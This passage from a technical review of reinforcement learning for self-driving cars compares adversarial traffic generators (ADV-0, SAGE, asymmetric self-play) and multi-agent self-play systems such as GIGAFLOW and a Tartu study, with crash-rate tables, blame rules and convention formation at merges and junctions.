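An attack that lowers the learning car's reward by τ more than another attack therefore gets about 2.7 times as much weight. When τ is close to zero, the opponent always picks the most damaging attack. This gave poorer results in the researchers' tests, probably because it overwhelmed the learning car early on. When τ is large, the choice is close to random. Of the values they tried, 0.1 worked best. ADV-0 also retrains the program that proposes the paths, so that new attacks appear as the learning car improves.

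*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares crash rates in recorded traffic and under four kinds of attack. SAGE is the method from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*.

| Training traffic | Recorded (%) | ADV-0 (%) | CAT (%) | SAGE (%) | Rule-based (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
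| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Cars trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every test, including under three kinds of attack they had not trained against. They also covered more of their route in recorded traffic, 74 per cent compared with 69 per cent for cars trained without attacks. Each figure averages 30 training runs, so gaps of several points are unlikely to be luck. However, the unfamiliar attacks were only partly new, because they alter scenes from the same collection of recordings as the training attacks.

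The researchers also selected dangerous scenes from real recordings and ran them with no opponent. When the other cars could react, the ADV-0 cars had near misses in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 90 per cent for cars trained on recorded traffic.

Adversarial training can lead a car to stop negotiating for gaps, and tests in recorded traffic may not reveal this drawback. Replayed cars never make room, so a car that has stopped negotiating does no worse in those tests. In the merging game, worst-case training hurts the car's performance only when it meets drivers who would have yielded.

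### Attacks that a driver could survive

A lifelike attack can still be impossible to avoid. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, make the opponent prove that its attack has a solution. A teacher controls the attacking car, and a student controls the car under attack. The teacher then takes the student's place and has to get through the same scene. Apart from terms that reward both for driving like people, the objectives are:

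teacher's reward = student's collisions − teacher's own collisions

student's reward = −student's collisions

If the student crashes and the teacher gets through, the teacher earns 1. If both crash, it earns 0, so ramming brings no benefit.

The teacher could make its own task easier by attacking gently when it also controls the car under attack. To prevent this, the program replays the attacking car's exact movements. It also uses separate networks for attacking and for demonstrating the solution, so that the demonstrator can't rely on coordination that the student has no way to learn.

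The researchers trained the student on recorded motorway traffic and tested it on more than 100 hand-written hazards absent from the training, such as cut-ins and sudden braking. The student collided in 8.2 per cent of them, compared with 40.4 per cent for a model trained only to imitate people, 13.7 per cent for one trained by ordinary self-play, and 12.7 per cent for one trained with an earlier adversarial method. In ordinary motorway traffic, the student had no collisions and drove about as much like the recorded drivers as the imitation model did.

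Removing parts of the teacher's objective shows what each limit contributes. In these runs, the complete version collided in 8.8 per cent of hazards instead of 8.2.

| Limits on the teacher | Collisions, ordinary motorway (%) | Collisions, hazards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 16.4 |
| Solvability only | 2.33 | 18.6 |
| Realism only | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| Both | 0.00 | 8.8 |

Training on impossible attacks, without the solvability condition, gave the student the fewest collisions in the hazards but made its normal driving worse. In ordinary traffic it swerved violently and needlessly, and sometimes crashed. Choosing a student by the hostile test alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

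The teacher also produced training scenes for two complete self-driving systems. After training on these scenes, the first system, which tracks each vehicle separately, had its collision rate in the hazards fall from 58 per cent to zero, and it covered only 3 per cent less distance in ordinary motorway scenes. The second system, which estimates which parts of the road are occupied, had its collision rate fall from 52 per cent to zero, but it covered 35 per cent less distance in the ordinary scenes. It lost just as much distance when the researchers trained it directly on the hazards, so the loss probably came from how that system responds to danger rather than from the teacher.

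These results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy, because the student is trained by calculating directly how its controls affect collisions rather than by trial and error.

Other methods use a different test of what is survivable. *FREA* (2024) estimates the situations from which the tested car could still escape, and uses this estimate to limit the opponent. It reports more near misses and far fewer unavoidable collisions. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method for generating test scenes, uses a formula. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment checked in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

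v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, this distance is 16.3 m. The formula leaves out reaction time, and a delay of half a second would add another 7 m. Some of the crashes it calls avoidable would therefore be beyond a real driver.

### Attacks for which the learning car is to blame

A driver who could have avoided a crash is not always responsible for it. Some designers therefore reward the opponent only when the tested car is at fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) assigns fault with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. A driver is responsible for a crash if they did not respond as the rules require once the situation became dangerous. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation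 of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) rewards its attacker on the same basis, even if the tested car hits a third vehicle.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) bases fault on a United Nations regulation that describes a "careful and competent" driver. The tested car is at fault for a crash if a computer model of that driver would have avoided it. Under the researchers' main model, the tested car was at fault in 88.7 per cent of the crashes that their opponent caused in city traffic, about twice the share for the best rival method. The share depends a good deal on the choice of model, as it was 79.7 and 97.1 per cent under two other models of a careful driver. At roundabouts, it was only 57.5 per cent under the main model. The researchers explain that a model that avoids crashes mainly by braking has fewer options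 on a curve.

Distelzweig and colleagues use a crude blame rule in their scoring, under which a stationary car is never at fault. This works in their test because a car that never reaches its goal scores zero. But if a designer made this rule the only safety term in a training reward, a learning car would have a reason to stop whenever a crash looked likely, even in the path of other traffic.

The blame rules described here come from work on testing, which aims to find failures. Many other hostile-traffic methods have the same aim. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* names Feng and colleagues (2023) among researchers who speed up the search for rare events, and notes that such methods are often used only for testing. A test generator only has to find a fair crash, but training must also produce a car that drives well when no other car is attacking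 it.

### How often to attack

Limits on the kind of attack leave open how many attacks the learning car should face. In the merging game, blocking passes every test above because people do block, the learning car can avoid a crash by waiting, and a car that pushes in from a slip road would usually be at fault. An opponent within these limits could still block every time and teach the learning car always to wait.

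Suppose instead that the opponent appears in a share m of merges and always blocks, while 99 per cent of drivers yield in the rest. If the learning car can't tell them apart, the chance that the other car yields is 0.99(1 − m). This is above the threshold of 0.954 only if m is below about 3.7 per cent, so the car will wait at every merge if the opponent appears in one merge in 25.

A learning car that can recognise an attack doesn't have to make this compromise, but an opponent may learn to avoid being recognised. In the earlier example, a driver who slowed early was a yielder with probability 0.973, and the car went. If one driver in ten were an opponent that always slowed and then blocked, that probability would fall to 0.846. The car would then stop relying on early slowing, even though it is a reliable sign of yielding among ordinary drivers.

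SAGE increases both the severity and the frequency of attacks gradually. It also treats the map as a strict limit, so that a path which stays on the road always ranks above one that leaves it. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* compares the resulting car with others in SAGE's own hostile scenes:

| Training traffic | Crashes (%) | Route covered (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
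|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 44 | 62 | 8.77 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33 | 50 | 5.99 |
| CAT | 37 | 58 | 6.85 |
| SAGE | 31 | 69 | 8.98 |

The cars trained on rule-based or CAT attacks crashed less than the car trained on recorded traffic, but they also drove much more slowly. The SAGE car crashed least and did not slow down. In the tests described earlier, it also coped well with attacks it had not trained against. Gradual mixing may not fully explain these results, because SAGE's attacks are also more realistic than CAT's and cross far fewer road lines.

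## Traffic that learns at the same time

An adversarial opponent learns to make the driving agent fail. In self-play, the other cars also learn, but each is rewarded for its own journey, and they obstruct one another because they need the same road.

Usually, one neural network drives every car in the scene and learns from all their experience. Asymmetric self-play, in which a teacher attacks a student, is a special case. Tang's zipper merge was an early, partial form of self-play, because scripted cars and earlier policies made up much of the traffic. In full self-play, the surrounding cars improve along with the learner, from swerving across lanes to driving competently, so the training tasks change without a designed curriculum.

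### One network, many drivers

Traffic would vary little if every car had the same reward, so in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) give each car its own. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, which was built at Apple, draws a set of reward weights for each car at the start of an episode and feeds them to a single network along with the car's observations. The network can then learn to drive cautiously under one set of reward weights and recklessly under another.

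The penalty for a collision, with speed in metres per second, is

α + 0.1 × speed

where α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint on the route earns 1. At 10 m/s, a car with α = 3 loses 4 points in a crash, while a car with α = 0 loses 1, which is what it earns from a single waypoint. If the second car is standing still when the crash happens, it loses nothing. The penalties for leaving the road, running a red light and driving uncomfortably vary in the same way. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic.

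A car receives its own weights but not those of other cars. It observes the position, size, heading and velocity of up to 20 nearby vehicles, but not their destinations. The network has no memory, so it can't take into account what a driver did a few seconds ago. It has to choose actions that work reasonably well with any kind of driver.

In the merging game, a low collision weight can produce a driver who blocks. Suppose the driver on the main road loses 2 points for the time spent yielding and C points for a crash. If a share q of merging cars go without waiting, a driver who blocks loses Cq points on average, so blocking is the better choice when C is below 2/q. With q = 0.1, that threshold is 20. If the program draws each driver's C evenly between 0 and 100, one driver in five will learn to block, although nobody wrote a rule for blocking. By the definitions used here, these drivers are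 uncooperative but not adversarial, since they gain nothing if the merging car fails.

GIGAFLOW also contains scripted obstruction. Up to 5 per cent of cars occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The network receives no signal that it is driving one of these cars, and the program leaves their data out of training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added them to train a defensive driver that doesn't need others to cooperate. The results below therefore come from learned and scripted obstruction together.

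### GIGAFLOW's results

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on 128 variants of eight CARLA maps. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The learning algorithm, a version of PPO, discards about 80 per cent of the recorded steps, because most driving is routine and a step that turns out almost exactly as expected has little effect on the policy.

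Learning to negotiate took a large part of this experience. In one test, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a motorway, and copies of the policy drive all the cars:

| Training steps | What the cars do at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Avoid collisions, but only cars on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Merge, but cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
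| 10 billion | Sometimes merge from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All get through reliably |

Researchers who stop training after a few million steps could therefore conclude that self-play doesn't teach merging, when the cars have had too little practice.

The trained policy also reacted to scripted changes in another car's behaviour. It overtook a car that stopped unexpectedly, changed lanes to avoid one that cut in, and turned left across oncoming traffic only when the oncoming car yielded.

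Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training it on any of them. The table gives scores out of 100, with CARLA scores from the Longest6 test.

| Benchmark | Other cars | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | IDM, following lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, following recorded paths | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

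The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings, but the IDM controls how the other cars speed up and brake, although the paper's abstract describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". Good scores there show that a policy trained among copies of itself can cope with rule-based cars, but they don't show how it would cope with people. The CARLA roads were also partly familiar to the policy, because its training maps were altered versions of CARLA's.

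The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers watched all of them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all of which were its fault. They blamed IDM cars for more than half, for example when one swerved into the policy's path. In most of the rest, the policy's car was already in a collision when the scene began, usually with a pedestrian. In CARLA, a third of the recorded infractions were gridlocks caused by the simulator's traffic.

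In the best-known result, the cars drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. For that test, however, the researchers gave every car the highest collision weight, removed the random disturbances to the cars' controls, made each car perceive itself as slightly larger than it was, and let the cars choose actions 15 times a second instead of about three. The figure measures how far careful copies can drive among one another between incidents, and is little evidence of how one careful car would fare among reckless ones.

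For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. Those drivers share the road with careless and distracted people. The simulated cars averaged about 20 km/h, taking 17.5 years to cover their 3 million km.

### A smaller attempt

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, at the University of Tartu, set out to build a similar system for their city and report the outcome in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu, with 32 vehicles in each 200 m square. Their two networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the better one, a transformer, trained on 57 years of driving.

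On three CARLA tests, the transformer's driving scores were between 17 and 29, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. Much of that gap is unrelated to other cars. The transformer often ignored stop signs when no one was coming, because the reward didn't cover them. At some red lights it drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the simulated line crossed only its own lane. Its collision rates in CARLA were broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's, but in Waymax it collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 0.43 per cent.

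Other cars mattered more when the policy got stuck, which happened on 17 per cent of CARLA routes. Tight turns caused some of these failures. In others, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while one of CARLA's scripted cars was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. In training, the other car would have been a copy of the policy, which might have backed up or squeezed past. If so, the policy didn't need to learn how to end a standoff alone.

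Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, but they did not measure this separately. Their review of 56 Waymax failures gives the conclusion some support. In 14 per cent, the policy hit a vehicle that braked in front of it or came from the side. In another 11 per cent, it moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Both kinds of collision could happen if the policy relied on other vehicles to make room, though poor control of the car could also explain some of the collisions.

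Their data from training show the effect of random reward weights more directly. The collision penalty is C × (1 + 0.1 × speed), where C is a random weight between 0 and 1, and reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. A car with C = 0.1 that crashes at 10 m/s therefore loses 0.2, less than it earns at the next waypoint. A collision ends the run only for cars with C of at least 0.5, so this car can also keep driving.

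About one car in ten has a weight below 0.1. If cars met at random, 19 per cent of pairs would include at least one such car, but these cars were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs and 8 per cent of collisions. When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers, which limits what a careful driver can do alone.

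The learning car gains from practice with reckless drivers it can avoid, but some crashes will happen whatever it does, and this limits what it can learn from reckless traffic. Adversarial training has the same problem with attacks that no driver could survive. In self-play, the designer can reduce the problem by assigning very low collision weights less often.

### How copies settle on a convention

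Drivers who learn together can also develop shared habits that work only among themselves. In the two-learner merging game described near the beginning, either car could end up giving way. A whole population of varied drivers can develop such habits too.

Suppose the penalty for a crash, C, varies evenly from 0 to 100 among both the merging cars and the main-road cars. The merging cars' other payoffs are the same as in the original game, and a main-road car loses 2 by yielding. In each round, the main-road cars first choose their best response to the share of merging cars that go. The merging cars then choose their best response to the share of main-road cars that yield. The table shows two populations that differ only in how many merging cars go at the start.

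| Round | Population A: main-road cars that yield (%) | Population A: merging cars that go (%) | Population B: main-road cars that yield (%) | Population B: merging cars that go (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 80 | 17 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 88 | 35 | 56 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 94 | 78 | 38 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Merging cars end up going first in population A, while main-road cars do in population B. Each convention works well among its own drivers, but a merging car from A that met main-road cars from B would crash every time. A small chance event early in training can decide which convention develops.

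Yan and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, learners will settle on some equilibrium. Their proof uses a potential function, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a car's own return whenever that car alone changes its policy. As each car improves its own return, the function rises until no car can raise it further by changing only its own policy, which is a Nash equilibrium. Such a function exists if each car's reward contains only terms that depend on its own driving, such as comfort, and terms that any two cars share equally, such as the same penalty for colliding. The proof also assumes that a car's movement depends only on its own controls.

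A simplified merging game meets these conditions. Let going be worth 10 to the merging car and waiting 4. Yielding costs the main-road car 2, and a crash costs each car 100. The potential is the sum of the two cars' own terms, with the crash counted once:

| | Main-road car yields | Main-road car blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car goes | 8 | −90 |
| Merging car waits | 2 | 4 |

If both cars hold back, the potential is 2. It rises to 8 if the merging car starts to go, and to 4 if the main-road car starts to block. At either value, neither car can improve by changing alone. The proof therefore guarantees that the cars will stop at a peak, but it may be the lower one, and the cars may not agree with drivers who learned elsewhere.

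The Tartu policy is an example of a learned convention. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The side road had a give-way line, so its car should have yielded. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the scenes. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

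The copies thus had a reliable way of deciding who should go first, but it did not depend on the road marking. A person on the main road would expect priority, and if the policy treated that person as it treats its copies, it would often pull out in front of them. It might still yield to someone who kept coming, since their car would move differently from a copy, but the scenes had no such driver.

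The same policy almost always followed another road rule, moving to the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 scenes that started in the wrong lane. One possible reason for the difference is that turning from the wrong lane means crossing the path of other cars, which is worth avoiding even if no other driver follows the rule. At a junction, either car can go first as long as both drivers expect the same order. Self-play encourages drivers to agree on an order, but not specifically the one in the highway code. To get that order, a designer has to encourage it through the reward or through examples.

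### Learning together or learning alone

Training every car at once makes sense only if it teaches something that fixed traffic does not. Yan and Liu make the most direct comparison, using the same merging task and reward to train one car jointly with its neighbours and another alone among IDM cars. Neither collided in 500 merges among cars that react, and each collided in about 3 per cent of merges among cars that kept a constant speed.

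Joint training therefore gave almost no extra protection against unresponsive drivers. The best-response argument predicts this, because the learned traffic also reacted. Both cars slowed to about 2 m/s on average among the constant-speed cars, so slowing down was not enough to protect them.

The true collision rates behind the two perfect results may also differ. A policy that collides in 0.6 per cent of merges would complete 500 of them without a collision about one time in twenty, so a result of zero for any one trained policy is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. That is about one collision in every 170 merges, which would be very poor on a busy road.

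The policies do differ on other measures. Among IDM cars, the jointly trained car averaged 5.7 m/s and the IDM-trained car 9.7 m/s, so joint training made the car slower in unfamiliar traffic. But the jointly trained car drove much more smoothly, and only the IDM-trained car collided in the recorded motorway traffic. This is the study's strongest evidence for joint training, although the recorded drivers could not react to either car.

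Cornelisse and colleagues compared self-play with training a single car among replayed human drivers. In replayed traffic, the cars trained among replays caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, compared with 2.1 per cent for ordinary self-play. When copies of the replay-trained policy drove all the cars, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that practising with changing, reactive partners helps make a policy robust.

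The results support that reading only weakly. The ordinary self-play policy had a collision rate of 1.0 per cent among its own copies, about the same as the replay-trained policy among its own, though the two rates may be measured slightly differently. Each policy did well in the traffic it trained in, and the replay-trained policy did only slightly worse in reactive traffic.

The results in *DriveZero* also make it hard to claim a general advantage for self-play, since adding it to the training helped only slightly on nuPlan. The standard policy, trained without self-play, already averaged 93.0 out of 100 over three sets of nuPlan scenes, each run with replayed and with reactive traffic, and outscored the recorded human drivers in all three. The Xiaomi team attributes the small benefit to the IDM cars in the test traffic, but that explanation is untested and would need a benchmark in which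 the other cars react as people do.

Scale and the choice of scenes may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Cornelisse and colleagues tested self-play policies in the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed others most often. A policy trained on ten scenes caused collisions with replayed cars 46 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained on 10,000 scenes. Self-play varies how the other cars drive, but it can't make up for too few roads and starting positions.

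### Half an hour of human driving

If self-play can settle on any of several conventions, a small push towards the human one might be enough. Cornelisse and colleagues tried this with recordings of people driving:

1. They took 200 recorded drives of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in total, and trained a network to imitate them. They call this network the anchor.
2. They froze the anchor, so that it no longer changed.
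3. They trained a new policy by self-play with PPO, and added a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the anchor's.

The penalty is λ times a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the policy meets. If τ(a) is the anchor's probability of action a, and π(a) is the policy's, the divergence is

D = Σ_a τ(a) ln(τ(a)/π(a))

Suppose the anchor waits at a certain gap 90 per cent of the time and goes the other 10 per cent. The divergence is 0.37 for a policy that goes half the time, 1.76 for one that goes 90 per cent of the time and 3.82 for one that goes 99 per cent of the time. The penalty grows without limit as the policy stops doing something that people usually do. But λ is only 0.075, so the policy can still depart from the anchor where the reward for doing so is large.

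It needs that freedom because the anchor drives badly. With 30 minutes of data, the anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic, while the policy trained with it did so in 97 per cent.

| Human driving used | Clean runs (%) | Collisions caused (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 94.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
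| 30 minutes | 96.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 97.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 97.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With half an hour of data, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions. SMART, the imitation model, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes after training on the equivalent of 52 days of driving. But the anchored policy left the road more often than the ordinary one, so the share of clean runs hardly changed. The result was still better for other road users, especially as the remaining collisions were less severe. Anchoring reduced the share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) from 23 per cent to 2 per cent.

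The anchored cars also kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, while the others took 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the way cars rush in ordinary self-play partly to discounting.

Their discount factor is 0.99 for each 0.1 seconds, so a five-second wait reduces the value of reaching the goal by about 40 per cent. In GIGAFLOW, the factor is 0.999 for each 0.3 seconds, so the same wait reduces that value by less than 2 per cent. GIGAFLOW also suspends its small time penalty while a car stands still, to encourage patience at junctions. Some of the pushiness that the anchor removed may therefore have come from the reward rather than from a convention among copies. Training without an anchor but with a discount factor closer to 1 would show how much of it did.

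In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of data reduced the collisions the policy caused from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent among replayed cars and from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent among IDM cars. Cornelisse and colleagues note that their nine-second training scenes contain few difficult interactions. Their suggested remedies include adding drivers who can't see others, as in GIGAFLOW, and further training among drivers who don't respond. Ordinary driving, to which the anchor is fitted, contains few examples of either. No people drove in these tests, so the results show compatibility with recorded drivers, who could not respond to the policy.

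Other researchers use more human data. *SPACeR* (2025) trains cars by self-play and rewards them for driving like a large model of human traffic, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. CoPO, described earlier, also makes learned traffic more considerate, but by giving each car a share in its neighbours' rewards. That can reduce blocking, but it doesn't teach the cars which of two workable conventions people use.

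### Pedestrians and cyclists

Cars also share the road with pedestrians and cyclists, who move and react differently. GIGAFLOW represents them by varying the size of its vehicles, down to about 0.8 m in length. All of these vehicles use the same driving network and the same physics, so a simulated pedestrian is in effect a very small car and can't step sideways as a person can.

*SHRED* (2026) instead trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own way of moving, rewards and destinations. Training starts from randomly generated scenes and uses no recorded movements. A car can meet a pedestrian who is also learning when to step out or wait.

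The Tartu system lacks this kind of interaction, because its training pedestrians follow fixed paths whatever the cars do. Sisask and colleagues tested the resulting policy at crossings. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39 per cent of scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crossing in 14 per cent of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and passed in front in 15 per cent.

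Passing behind a moving pedestrian avoids a collision and loses little time, so it is a sensible response to someone on a fixed path. Stopping for a person at the kerb is useful only if that person crosses because the car has stopped. None of the pedestrians in training did that, so the car could not learn that stopping could help pedestrians.
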